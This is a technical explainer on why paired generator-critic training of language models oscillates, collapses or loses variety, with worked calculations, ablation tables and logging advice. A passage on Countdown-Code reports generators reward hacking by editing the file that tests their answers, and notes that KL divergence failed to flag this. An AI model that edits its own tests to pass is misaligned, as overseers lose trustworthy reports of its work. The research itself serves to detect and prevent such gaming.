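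It is also unclear whether the underlying instability occurs with text. Earlier work that Mescheder and colleagues cite proved local convergence without a penalty when the real and generated distributions are spread out smoothly. The instability arises when the data occupy only a thin part of the space, as images do. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle its distribution overlaps with the reference distribution everywhere. But for each prompt, a GAD critic receives one reference answer and eight answers from the generator, which almost never match the reference. In practice, the critic may therefore keep a slope that nothing corrects, as the Dirac-GAN's critic can.

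### Overshooting a perfect critic

In the xy game, the critic lags behind the generator, so y reflects an earlier value of x. A perfect critic that updated instantly would remove this lag, but the pair could still fail to settle if the generator moved too far in each round.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) supplies a formula for such a move. In its method, SPIN, each new version of a model learns to tell human answers from those of the previous version, and then becomes the generator for the next round. The ideal new generator maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current generator. The exact solution is

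new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

With the density-ratio reward log[p(y)/π(y)], this becomes π(y) · [p(y)/π(y)]^(1/β), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The following calculation is simplified and is not a published result. It assumes a perfect critic and a generator that makes exactly this move in every round. As in the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the generator starts with the reverse.

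The log-odds of A are log[π(A)/π(B)]. They are log 4, or 1.39, for the teacher and −1.39 for the generator, so the generator's error is −2.77. The critic scores A above B by 2.77, which is the error with its sign reversed. The update adds this gap, divided by β, to the generator's log-odds. Therefore

new error = old error × (1 − 1/β)

The error shrinks only if 1 − 1/β lies between −1 and 1, which requires β to be above 0.5.

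| β | Error multiplied by | Share of A after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 96.2% | 53.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 98.5% | 20% | 98.5% |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.998% |

At β = 0.5, the generator alternates forever between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.985, 0.015), even though the critic is right about every answer in every round. At β = 0.4, the swings get larger.

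The formula comes from a theorem in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, which concludes that training "naturally converges" to the human distribution and notes that a larger penalty makes it steadier. The paper doesn't mention that, when the penalty is below 0.5, the formula implies training won't converge. The experiments ran for four rounds, and the results seemed to level off. The average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 percentage points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. Four rounds are enough to show diminishing returns but could miss a slow oscillation. SPIN also has an advantage over most pairs because the critic and the new generator share the same weights. Training one produces the other, so neither can get ahead of the other within a round.

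A lag in the critic makes the threshold stricter. If the critic is one round out of date, its scores compare the teacher with the generator's previous version, and the error shrinks only when β is above 1. At β = 1, which is ideal for an up-to-date critic, the share of A in successive rounds is 80%, 98.5%, 98.5%, 80%, 20% and 20%, and then the sequence repeats. The generator matches the teacher's proportions after one round, then overshoots because the critic's scores still correct for the old error. This is a discrete version of the Dirac-GAN's problem, and it applies to text.

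The choice of reference model matters too. SPIN penalises movement away from the current generator, whereas GRPO usually penalises distance from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a fixed reference and exact updates, the generator again settles only if β is above 1, and it settles short of the teacher. At β = 2 it settles at an A share of 39%. At β = 1 it reaches 80% in the first round, and a perfect critic then scores A and B equally. This leaves only the penalty, which pulls the generator back to 20%, and the cycle starts again.

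These thresholds do not carry over to real training, so they are not recommended settings. GAD uses β = 0.001 and does not diverge, since a GRPO update does not jump to the exact solution. Chi and colleagues use a learning rate of one millionth in the adversarial phase, so each update covers only a small part of the distance to that solution before the critic changes again. The learning rate and the number of generator steps between critic updates then limit how far the generator moves, as β does in the calculation. In real training, too, a generator can probably overshoot even a perfect critic if it moves too far between the critic's updates.

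### When the critic is too strong

The generator learns only from differences between the rewards its own answers receive, so a very accurate critic can leave it with little to learn from. Suppose the critic gives a yes/no verdict on each answer, GRPO uses groups of eight, and each answer independently has a probability q of fooling the critic. All eight rewards are the same with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which approaches 1 as q approaches 0. When they are the same, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no gradient.

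| Chance of fooling the critic | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

In a batch of 256 prompts, a generator that fools the critic 1% of the time learns from about 20. Any KL penalty still applies to the other 236, so on those prompts the generator is only pulled towards the reference model. The formula is symmetrical, so a critic that accepts 99% of answers is as uninformative as one that rejects 99%. This arithmetic depends only on the rewards, so it applies to models of any size. Its weak point is the assumption that all prompts are equally hard. If the generator fools the critic half the time on a few prompts and never on the rest, it will learn from those few.

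The groups that do produce a gradient can amplify the critic's random errors. If one answer in eight fools the critic, its advantage is +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. If that answer got through only because of a random error, the generator still receives one of the strongest training signals in the batch for it.

A critic that outputs a number avoids exact ties, but it can be too strong in another way. Suppose it already scores the reference answer 10 points above everything the generator writes. The critic's loss on such a pair is about 0.00005. If the gap for one answer grows to 12, the loss falls to about 0.000006, a change too small to have much effect on the critic's weights. At that point, training teaches the critic almost nothing more about how to rank the generator's answers against each other, and GRPO uses only that ranking.

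Chi and colleagues tested both kinds of imbalance in GAD. They removed one half of the warm-up at a time for the 7-billion-weight Qwen student. In separate runs, they paired the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight students with larger critics.

| Student and training | LMSYS score | Average on the other three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, plain imitation | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion, full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
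| 7 billion, no warm-up for the generator | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion, no warm-up for the critic | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion, with a 14-billion-weight critic | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3 billion, full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion, with a 7-billion-weight critic | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without its warm-up, the generator starts adversarial training with answers that differ greatly from the teacher's. Chi and colleagues think the critic can then tell the two apart too easily to be useful. This is plausible, but skipping the warm-up also deprives the generator of a round of imitation, which would itself lower its score. The larger critics are a cleaner test of excess strength. The 7-billion-weight critic lowered the smaller student's score by about a point, while the 14-billion-weight critic lowered the larger student's by 0.3 points or less, which the choice of checkpoint alone could produce. A larger critic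 also can't start as a copy of the generator, as the critic does in standard GAD. A stronger critic therefore doesn't automatically help, but these results don't establish that its strength lowered the scores.

### When the critic is too weak

Removing the critic's warm-up did more damage, leaving the student below plain imitation on both measures. Chi and colleagues explain that an untrained critic gives too little information to a generator that has already had a full round of imitation.

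Because of GRPO's normalisation, a critic whose scores carry little information can still do a lot of harm. Suppose that real differences between the answers in a group have a standard deviation of 1 point and the critic's random errors have one of 0.1. Real differences then account for 99% of the variance in the scores. If the generator's answers later become so similar that their real differences shrink to 0.05 points, while the critic's errors stay at 0.1, that share falls to 20%. Normalisation keeps the advantages as large as before, even though they now consist mostly of noise. Without it, they would be about nine times smaller and the noise would have little effect.

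In the two-answer example, normalisation cancels out the size of the critic's preference. Take a group with six A answers and two B answers. If the critic prefers A, each A gets an advantage of +0.58 and each B gets −1.73, whether the gap between their scores is 2.77 or 0.01. A generator at 79% therefore gets the same push from this group as a generator at 20%. It overshoots 80%, the critic's preference reverses, and the generator is pushed back just as hard. An accurate critic's scores flatten as the generator approaches the reference, which would damp the pair much as the penalty damps the xy game, but normalisation removes this damping. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only matters when the scores are nearly identical.

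This result doesn't depend on model size either, but its practical importance depends on the learning rate. With small steps, the generator keeps moving around the match but stays close to it. Cai and colleagues removed the normalisation from RARO because they found it introduced bias. GAD keeps the normalisation and still works, perhaps because its students never get close enough to the teacher for noise to dominate.

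A weak critic can also stop training entirely. When Cai and colleagues had the critic give its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the critic declared every comparison a tie. Because RARO rewards ties, this was the best policy for a critic that could not tell the answers apart, but constant ties gave the generator nothing to learn from.

### Going round in circles through whole strategies

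Besides cycles in which a quantity overshoots and returns, a pair can cycle through different kinds of answer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a prompt that could get a correct answer, a hallucinated (made-up) one or an unhelpful refusal. After an update, the generator may switch from hallucinating to refusing. The critic's next batch contains many refusals and hardly any hallucinations, so the critic gets little training on hallucinations even though the generator could go back to them.

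This can start even if the critic forgets nothing. Suppose the teacher hallucinates in 1% of its answers to this prompt and the generator in 50%. Compared with an answer that both models give equally often, a hallucination scores log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. Once the generator has cut its rate to 0.1%, the same hallucination scores log(0.01/0.001), or about +2.3. With small steps, the generator would return to the teacher's 1% and stop, but with large ones it would overshoot, and the critic would have to correct the hallucinations again.

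Such cycles are possible because "beats" need not be transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so no move is best. The same can happen with a critic that catches only the fault it was last trained on. When the critic learns to catch padding, the generator can switch to false citations, and when the critic learns to catch those, the generator can switch to flattery. Once the critic has been trained on flattery, it no longer catches padding, so the generator can return to it. Each new version of the generator does better against the current critic than the previous version would, but the generator makes no overall progress.

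Cai and colleagues saw something close to this when training a real generator and critic. RARO normally builds half of the critic's examples from the generator's past answers. When they trained the critic only on current answers, its reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and training came to a halt. They conclude that the generator was rotating through a fixed set of tricks as the critic forgot them. The training curve shows the swings and the collapse, but the rotation is an interpretation. Including past answers prevented the problem, which supports it.

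The evidence from GAD is weaker. In the run by Ma and colleagues, the critic's accuracy on fresh answers averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points over time, and once fell to 41%. That drop is too large to be sampling noise, and it suggests that the generator briefly got ahead of the critic. But showing a cycle would take more than a few brief dips; someone would have to find the same kinds of answer disappearing and returning.

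Training can also oscillate while making real progress, as it did in RARO's poetry run. Cai and colleagues note that a critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that some of the oscillation could arise because several styles of poem are equally good. Sharing weights between the two roles may add to RARO's instability, since their updates can conflict.

### Why a flat win rate proves nothing

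Developers often watch the critic's accuracy, or the generator's win rate, to see whether a pair has settled. The xy game shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the generator can write in two styles, and the critic earns its reward by guessing which one the generator used. The generator uses the first style with probability ½ + x, and the critic guesses the first style with probability ½ + y. The critic is right with probability

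(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy

The critic is trained to raise xy and the generator to lower it, so this is the original game. If the pair circles the equilibrium at a distance of 0.3, the generator's use of the first style swings between 20% and 80%, and the critic's guesses swing just as widely. Yet the critic's accuracy only moves between 41% and 59%, and it averages 50% over a full cycle, the same as if both models had settled at the equilibrium. A chart of accuracy averaged over a few hundred steps would show a flat line.

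Averaging over many prompts can remove even the remaining wobble. If the pair is at a different point in the cycle on each prompt, the highs on some prompts cancel the lows on others at every step. The average can then stay steady while the generator's behaviour on every prompt keeps changing.

Cross-play, which tests the generator against critics from other points in training, exposes the cycle. When the generator uses the first style 80% of the time, its current critic is right half the time. A critic from a quarter of a cycle later, which guesses the first style 80% of the time, would be right 68% of the time, and one from a quarter of a cycle earlier only 32%. If the pair had settled, critics from all these checkpoints would do equally well against the generator. If both models had been improving steadily, newer critics would beat older ones against every version of the generator, but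 here the best critic depends on the version.

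## What keeps paired training stable in practice?

Developers who train a generator and a critic together usually combine several stabilising measures, so a successful run doesn't show which ones were necessary. An ablation, which trains the same pair again with one measure removed, gives better evidence. Researchers have run ablations on warm-up, showing the critic old answers, side-by-side comparison, ties and limits on what the critic reads. Successful runs have also included pausing a critic that has become too accurate and training the critic only on answers that pass a check, but no ablation has yet tested either measure.

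### Warm-up

GAD warms up both models before adversarial training, and the critic's warm-up seems to matter more. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored lower than one trained by plain imitation, while removing the student's warm-up did less damage. On the three test sets other than LMSYS, the student trained without the critic's warm-up averaged 47.7, below the 48.3 it scored before any training.

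GRPO's normalisation amplifies an untrained critic's nearly random scores, so the first updates may have undone some of what the student had learned. The warm-up takes a third of GAD's training steps, though many developers would run the imitation half of it anyway.

A critic can also be warmed up for too long. Once it easily separates the two kinds of answer, further training does little to improve how it ranks the generator's answers against each other. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) uses a stopping rule to prevent this. Its generator writes the missing reasoning behind another model's answer, and its critic learns to tell this reasoning from genuine reasoning. The critic's warm-up ends as soon as it gives the genuine text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated text. This rule adapts to the difficulty of the task better than a fixed number of steps, but Wang's experiments compare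 sets of training data and don't test the rule.

### Showing the critic old answers

Ma and colleagues, at Meta, add to GAD a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. Half of every critic batch comes from this pool and half from the current student. The student still learns only from its own new answers. The old comparisons replace new ones in the batch, so the critic needs no more computation than in GAD.

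The pool changes what the best possible score measures, because the critic now compares the teacher with a mixture of present and past students. In the two-answer example, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20%. If the pool contains A half the time, the mixture contains it 35% of the time, and the gap between the two scores becomes

log [(0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65)] ≈ 2.01

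instead of 2.77. The critic still prefers A, but it reacts less strongly to the student's latest version.

This also introduces a bias. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80% while the pool still averages 50%. An accurate critic of the current student would score A and B equally. But the mixture contains A only 65% of the time, so the pooled critic still scores A 0.77 higher than B and pushes the student above 80%. The bias lasts until the pool catches up with the student. In these runs the pool covered only 16 steps, so the bias was probably small.

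Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the critic's scores more accurate if it reduces their variance by more than the square of the bias. For example, if the pool lowers the variance from 1.0 to 0.7, it helps as long as the squared bias is below 0.3. The proof assumes this reduction in variance, which isn't guaranteed because the critic sees only half as many new comparisons per step.

The simplified overshooting calculation from the previous section can also include a pool, though neither version is a published result. With a perfect critic and no pool, the generator settles only if β is above 0.5. If half of the critic's batch comes evenly from the last 16 rounds, the limit near the match falls to 0.25. The critic's scores then react half as strongly to the generator's latest move, and earlier swings in opposite directions cancel out in the pool. A pool that holds only the previous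 round leaves the limit at 0.5.

This damping depends on the size of the critic's scores, but GRPO's normalisation removes differences in scale. When there are only two kinds of answer, score gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 produce identical advantages. In GAD, the pool can therefore help only by changing the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group, as Ma and colleagues point out. In methods that drop the normalisation, such as RARO, the pool could also damp the pair directly.

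The pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD across two students and three judges. In four of the six student-judge combinations, this gain was at least as large as GAD's own gain over plain imitation. The pool also scored higher in all 24 comparisons on individual test sets, although these aren't independent because they share prompts and answers. Only the critic's training data differed between the two methods, which makes this one of the cleaner ablations.

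The evidence that the pool made training steadier is weaker. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the critic's accuracy fell below 50% dropped from six to one. Its lowest accuracy rose from 41% to 46%, and the standard deviation fell from 8.7 to 6.8 percentage points. Because consecutive measurements are related, the six dips may represent only one or two episodes.

RARO, whose pool keeps all past answers, provides stronger evidence that memory prevents instability. When Cai and colleagues removed the pool, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, and training showed the swings and collapse described earlier. GAD's pool covers 16 steps, so it would contain no example of a trick from 100 steps ago and probably smooths the critic's training more than it prevents forgetting. A longer memory prevents forgetting better, but it introduces more bias because many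 of the stored answers date from when the generator was much weaker.

### Pausing the critic and filtering its examples

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a critic to tasks that already have an automatic check. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

(1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the critic's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, which humans wrote for two of the three tasks. In bug fixing, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. In story writing, the generator's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

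VARL updates the critic only when its accuracy on the generator's latest batch is below 80%. Pausing the critic gives the generator time to catch up. Otherwise, the critic could become overconfident and give different answers nearly the same reward. Suppose one answer is slightly more human-like than another, so the critic's log-odds for it are 0.5 higher. If the critic gives the weaker answer a probability of 20%, the rewards differ by 0.092. If it gives that answer only 1%, they differ by 0.006. Because VARL leaves out GRPO's normalisation, the overconfident critic would reduce the generator's learning signal by a factor of about 14.

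GAD's critic, which was trained without any pausing, had an average accuracy near the level at which VARL would stop updating it. VARL's critic judges one answer at a time, whereas GAD's accuracy measures how often the critic ranks a pair correctly, which is easier. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same spread, VARL's threshold of 80% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 88% on pairs, and GAD's critic averaged 89%.

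The critic doesn't update while its training is paused, so the generator can exploit its mistakes. Training resumes once these exploits push the critic's accuracy below 80%, but this may take a while. Suppose accuracy weights human and generated answers equally, and the critic misclassifies only answers that use one particular trick. The trick can then spread to 40% of the generated answers before the critic starts training again.

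VARL also trains the critic only on generated answers that pass the check, so the critic has to learn how correct generated answers differ from human ones. Without this filter, the critic could learn only to recognise wrong programs, labelling those as generated and everything else as human. If half of the generator's programs are wrong, this critic is right 75% of the time on a batch with equal numbers of human and generated programs, without having learned anything about human style. That doesn't help the generator improve, because wrong programs get no reward anyway. However, the filter reduces the amount of training material, severely early on if few answers pass.

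Damani and colleagues combine these measures with a 20-step critic warm-up and two stores of old answers. One store holds the most recent passing answers, and the other holds a roughly uniform sample of all passing answers so far. Each supplies half of the generated answers in the critic's batches. The experiments in their analysis keep all these measures, so how much each contributes is unknown. They say their engineering reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

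In the main story experiment, the critic reads a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the generator's stories then swung widely, and the judge that compared them with human stories gave lower scores. Describing each story requires an extra model call, and the critic can't correct a fault that the description omits. Still, the experiment suggests that limiting the critic's input can stabilise a pair by removing shortcuts such as length.

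Another experiment compared multiplying the two parts of the reward with adding them. The choice made little difference in bug fixing but a large one in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the generator can cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. A cheating answer that the critic detects still earns 1 for passing if the parts are added, but almost nothing if they are multiplied. Under VARL, cheating became more common around step 30 and then fell back to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Generators trained on the flawed test alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

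The density ratio alone doesn't explain how low cheating fell. OpenAI's o4-mini, which produced the demonstrations, also cheated in about 10% of them. If a generator cheated only 1% of the time, and its cheating looked like the cheating in the demonstrations, a perfect critic would reward it for cheating more. The generator may have cheated in a different way that the critic could recognise.

### Comparing answers and allowing ties

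Cai and colleagues ran the most complete set of ablations for any of these methods. They removed five parts of RARO one at a time and measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | What happened to training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | Rewards stayed stable |
| One model for each role | 39.4 | No particular failure reported |
| No ties | 38.6 | No particular failure reported |
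| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 | Generator's reward varied widely |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9 | Critic always declared a tie |
| No old answers | 35.4 | Critic's reward swung, then training stalled |

The best other method without a verifier scored 37.7%, so RARO would have lost its lead if any one of old answers, written reasoning or side-by-side comparison had been removed. The choice of test problems gives each accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the losses from removing ties or shared weights, 2.7 and 1.9 points, could easily be chance. The standard deviation leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large in adversarial training.

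Having a reward for ties seems to matter more than its exact value. Changing the generator's tie reward from 0.6 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on the validation problems from 42.0% to 40.8%, and an intermediate value gave 40.2%. Tie rewards of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 for the critic gave 41.1%, 42.0% and 40.7%. These differences are too small to identify a best setting, and the method doesn't appear to need careful tuning of the tie rewards.

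GAD's critic outputs a number and can't declare a tie, but it also benefited from being trained on comparisons between answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which introduced GAD, tested replacing the critic's pairwise loss with the loss from *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which classifies each answer separately. The 3-billion-weight student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9 on LMSYS and from 47.9 to 46.4 on the other test sets. Plain imitation had scored 47.5 and 46.2, so the change removed most of GAD's advantage over it.

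The theory doesn't predict this loss, because a perfect critic would rank answers by log(p/π) under either objective. The difference must come from how real critics learn. When a critic compares two answers to the same prompt, anything that affects both scores equally cancels out. A critic that classifies each answer separately also has to learn the right overall score level for each prompt, which GRPO then discards by subtracting the group mean.

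Comparing answers requires a reference answer for each prompt, which both methods already have. RARO's critic also has to read two answers and write out its reasoning for every verdict, which accounts for much of the extra time per step. Cai and colleagues can shift training effort between the generator and the critic by weighting their losses. They gave the critic's loss eight times the weight of the generator's on DeepMath and equal weight on Countdown.

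### One score per answer or one per token

A critic that scores every token could in principle tell the generator where its reasoning went wrong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares such a critic with coarser ones. Its method, R-AIRL, first trains the critic alone for 250 steps, a setting taken from earlier adversarial distillation work, and then alternates between training the generator and the critic. The method was tested on nine combinations of generator and dataset, three of which appear below. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro difficult exam questions and MedReason clinical questions.

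| Dataset and generator | Imitation (%) | Score at last token | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

A single score at the last token worked best in seven of the nine combinations, and each of the other two versions worked best in one. The effect ranged from 47 points on GSM8K to almost nothing on MedReason. Even the best version of R-AIRL did worse than imitation in two combinations.

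Fanconi and colleagues attribute the advantage of coarse scores to their lower variance. Their labeling method probably also contributes, because they label a whole chain of reasoning as bad if its final answer differs from the expert's. If a 200-token solution goes wrong at token 180, a critic that scores every token learns to mark the 179 sound tokens before it as bad, while one that scores only the last token can base its score on the whole solution.

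The experiment doesn't show that feedback on individual tokens is harmful, because the generator never received any. In all three versions, R-AIRL averages the scores across the answer and gives every token the same advantage. Scoring more tokens therefore made the average less reliable without giving the generator more detailed guidance.

Finer scores are useful outside training. Fanconi and colleagues found that the critic could locate errors in a chain of reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy, whereas a single score for the whole answer can't show where an error is. A developer might therefore train the generator with one score per answer and use a separate, finer critic to locate errors in its reasoning.

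R-AIRL is also meant to keep the critic from relying on style. Its good examples include the generator's own reasoning when the final answer agrees with the expert's, and its bad examples include expert reasoning with errors added on purpose. Both writing styles therefore appear in both the good and the bad examples. This resembles VARL's filter but goes further by treating some of the generator's work as good.

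### How large the critic should be

Wang concluded that the critic should be at least as large as the generator. Wang had first assumed that a small model could judge a larger one, but within a few hundred steps the small critic had learned shortcuts for telling genuine reasoning from generated reasoning. It scored well on held-out pairs, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from.

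This is a brief observation by a single researcher, who gives no figures for either model's size or the critic's accuracy. The shortcut could also have come from the training data, in which case a larger critic might have found it too. But the result is plausible, and it is the opposite of what happened in GAD, where critics about twice the student's size lowered the student's scores. Neither experiment isolates the effect of size. Equal size is a reasonable default because it avoids both problems and lets the critic start as a copy of the generator, but it requires a second large model in memory unless the two roles share weights.

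### What to log during a run

Most curves from a paired training run depend on both models, so developers need to log at least one other measurement alongside each curve.

| Curve | What it can hide | What to log with it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's accuracy on its training batch | Easy old answers that raise the average | Accuracy on new answers alone |
| Critic's accuracy on new answers | Whether the critic or the generator changed; cycles | Accuracy on a fixed set of saved answers; cross-play |
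| Generator's average reward | Drift in the scale of the scores | Gap between the reference's and the generator's scores |
| Advantages after normalisation | Preferences that have shrunk to noise | Spread of the raw rewards; share of groups with identical rewards |
| Share of ties | Ties between right and wrong answers | Ties on problems with known answers |
| Average answer length | Exploits that don't affect length | A sample of answers for people to read |
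| KL divergence from the starting model | Cheating that reuses familiar text | Pass rate on a test the generator can't edit |
| Outside judge's score | The judge's own preferences | A second judge with a different prompt |

Accuracy is easy to misread when the critic trains on a mix of old and new answers. If it judges 98% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones correctly, its accuracy on a batch with equal numbers of each is 79%. A developer who sees only this figure might pause the critic's training while it is still struggling with the current generator's answers.

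Testing the critic on a fixed set of saved answers from several checkpoints helps to separate changes in the critic from changes in the generator. If the critic's accuracy on these answers falls, it has forgotten something, because the answers can't change. In a simpler version of this test, Ma and colleagues used the final critics from GAD and from the version with a pool to score the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The two critics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool had changed the rewards somewhat. Repeating the test throughout a run would show when such differences arise.

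The generator's average reward is especially unreliable in GAD. The critic's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the critic could add 5 points to every score without affecting its loss. The average reward would then rise by 5 points even if the generator hadn't changed.

In Countdown-Code, generators that cheated scored high on the flawed test, and only a protected copy of the test revealed the problem. KL divergence from the starting model was not a reliable warning either. Damani and colleagues explain that a cheating answer can reuse much of that model's wording and so stay close to it token by token. Even when a protected test is impractical to run on every answer, running it on a small sample would reveal widespread cheating.

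An outside judge scores the pair by the same standard throughout training. Wang stopped after five rounds because the judge's average score for the generated reasoning had levelled off. By then it had risen from 0.54 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 for genuine reasoning. When the critic chose the best of four generated versions, the score rose to 0.82. Text can't resemble genuine reasoning more closely than genuine reasoning does, so a score that far above 0.66 reflects what the judge scores as typical. If the aim is to match genuine reasoning, 0.66 is a better target than the highest score the pair can reach.

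A second judge can help detect when a generator is adapting to the first judge's preferences. In VARL's story experiment, one model judged the stories during training, and a stronger model with a different prompt judged the final results. If a developer ran both judges throughout training and only the first judge's scores kept rising, the generator would probably be adapting to that judge.

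## Why does the generator's output lose variety?

Most of the curves in a training log, including an outside judge's score, come from grading answers one at a time. These curves can all look good even when the generator has collapsed into writing nearly the same answer every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that each of those answers is good on its own, so grading them individually can't reveal the collapse.

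Some loss of variety is desirable, since a generator that stops giving wrong answers produces a smaller range of answers. Only the loss of equally valid answers counts as mode collapse, as in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026). Mode collapse can have three causes. The training objective may favour a single answer, the critic may not detect that an answer comes up too often, and the training algorithm tends to make common answers more common.

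### Measuring variety

Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the generator's own answers, where π(y) is the probability that the generator gives answer y. It is zero if the generator always gives the same answer and log 4, about 1.39, if it chooses among four answers with equal probability. For long texts, researchers usually average it per token. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-word sequences in a sample of answers, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU measures how many of an answer's word sequences also appear in the other answers, so a high value means low variety. Embedding spread uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and measures how far apart the lists are. One version, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers.

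These measures can give conflicting results. In a made-up example, two generators suggest something to do at the weekend. The first is equally likely to produce "You could try painting this weekend" or the same sentence with fishing, baking or chess in place of painting. The second is equally likely to produce "Go hiking in the nearby hills", "Take a long walk through woodland", "Why not follow a country footpath" or "Explore some quiet trails on foot". The Vendi scores below assume a similarity of 0.3 between any two of the first generator's answers and 0.9 between any two of the second's.

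| Measure | Four activities, one template | One activity, four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over whole answers | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 55% | 100% |
| Self-BLEU, sequences of one and two words | 0.71 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish the two generators, and both word-based measures score the second as more varied, even though its outputs all express the same idea. Diversity measures also disagree on real models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that after post-training, the embeddings of stories became more alike, but the stories remained distinct on a measure of their logical relations.

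### An objective with one best answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. If a fixed reward ranks one answer above every other, as in the earlier example of a frozen critic, the best policy gives that answer every time. If several answers tie for the highest reward, a policy that gives only one of them has the same expected reward as a policy that gives them all. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to this objective and treats the KL penalty only as something that counteracts it.

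With the penalty, the best policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). Every answer the reference model might give therefore keeps some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the generator can't collapse. That guarantee is weak because the remaining probability can be tiny. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and they earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, the best policy gives the first 1.28 times as often as the second at β = 0.04, but about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.001. If the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) identifies the same two conditions, a weak penalty and equal rewards, as common settings in which the best policy itself concentrates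 on few answers.

By contrast, a generator trained against an ideal discriminator does best by matching the reference proportions, as the density ratio implies. This assumes that the generator can match them.

In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 had several peaks, but the student could only form a single bell curve, so it couldn't match the teacher. Plain imitation spread the student's probability across all the teacher's peaks and the gaps between them. GAD concentrated it on peaks that the student could reach.

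The two methods penalise different mistakes. Imitation minimises the average of log(p/π) over the teacher's answers, which penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher does. With a perfect discriminator, the student learns to minimise the average of log(π/p) over its own answers, which penalises it for giving answers the teacher rarely gives. Suppose the teacher gives 2 and 7 each 45% of the time and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other eight numbers. One student gives all ten numbers equally often. Another gives 2 in 90% of its answers and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other nine numbers.

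| Student | Imitation's loss | Loss under a perfect discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| All ten numbers equally | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 2 in 90% of answers | 1.37 | 0.57 |

The first student scores better on imitation, even though 80% of its answers are numbers that the teacher seldom gives. The discriminator gives a better score to the second student, which almost never answers 7. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly predicts that, when rewards only mark answers valid or invalid and the model can't reach the ideal distribution, it tends to collapse under a weak KL penalty, because any gain in validity outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

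The toy student was built with a single peak, whereas a language model can produce many different kinds of answer. The experiment therefore shows that GAD tends to concentrate the output when the student lacks capacity, but not how much variety the real students lost, which Chi and colleagues do not report. They measured how many word sequences the students shared with the teacher, and found that the imitation student shared more but scored lower. They see this concentration as an advantage for distillation, which is reasonable if users want one good answer but less so if they want ten different ideas.

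### A critic that reads one answer at a time

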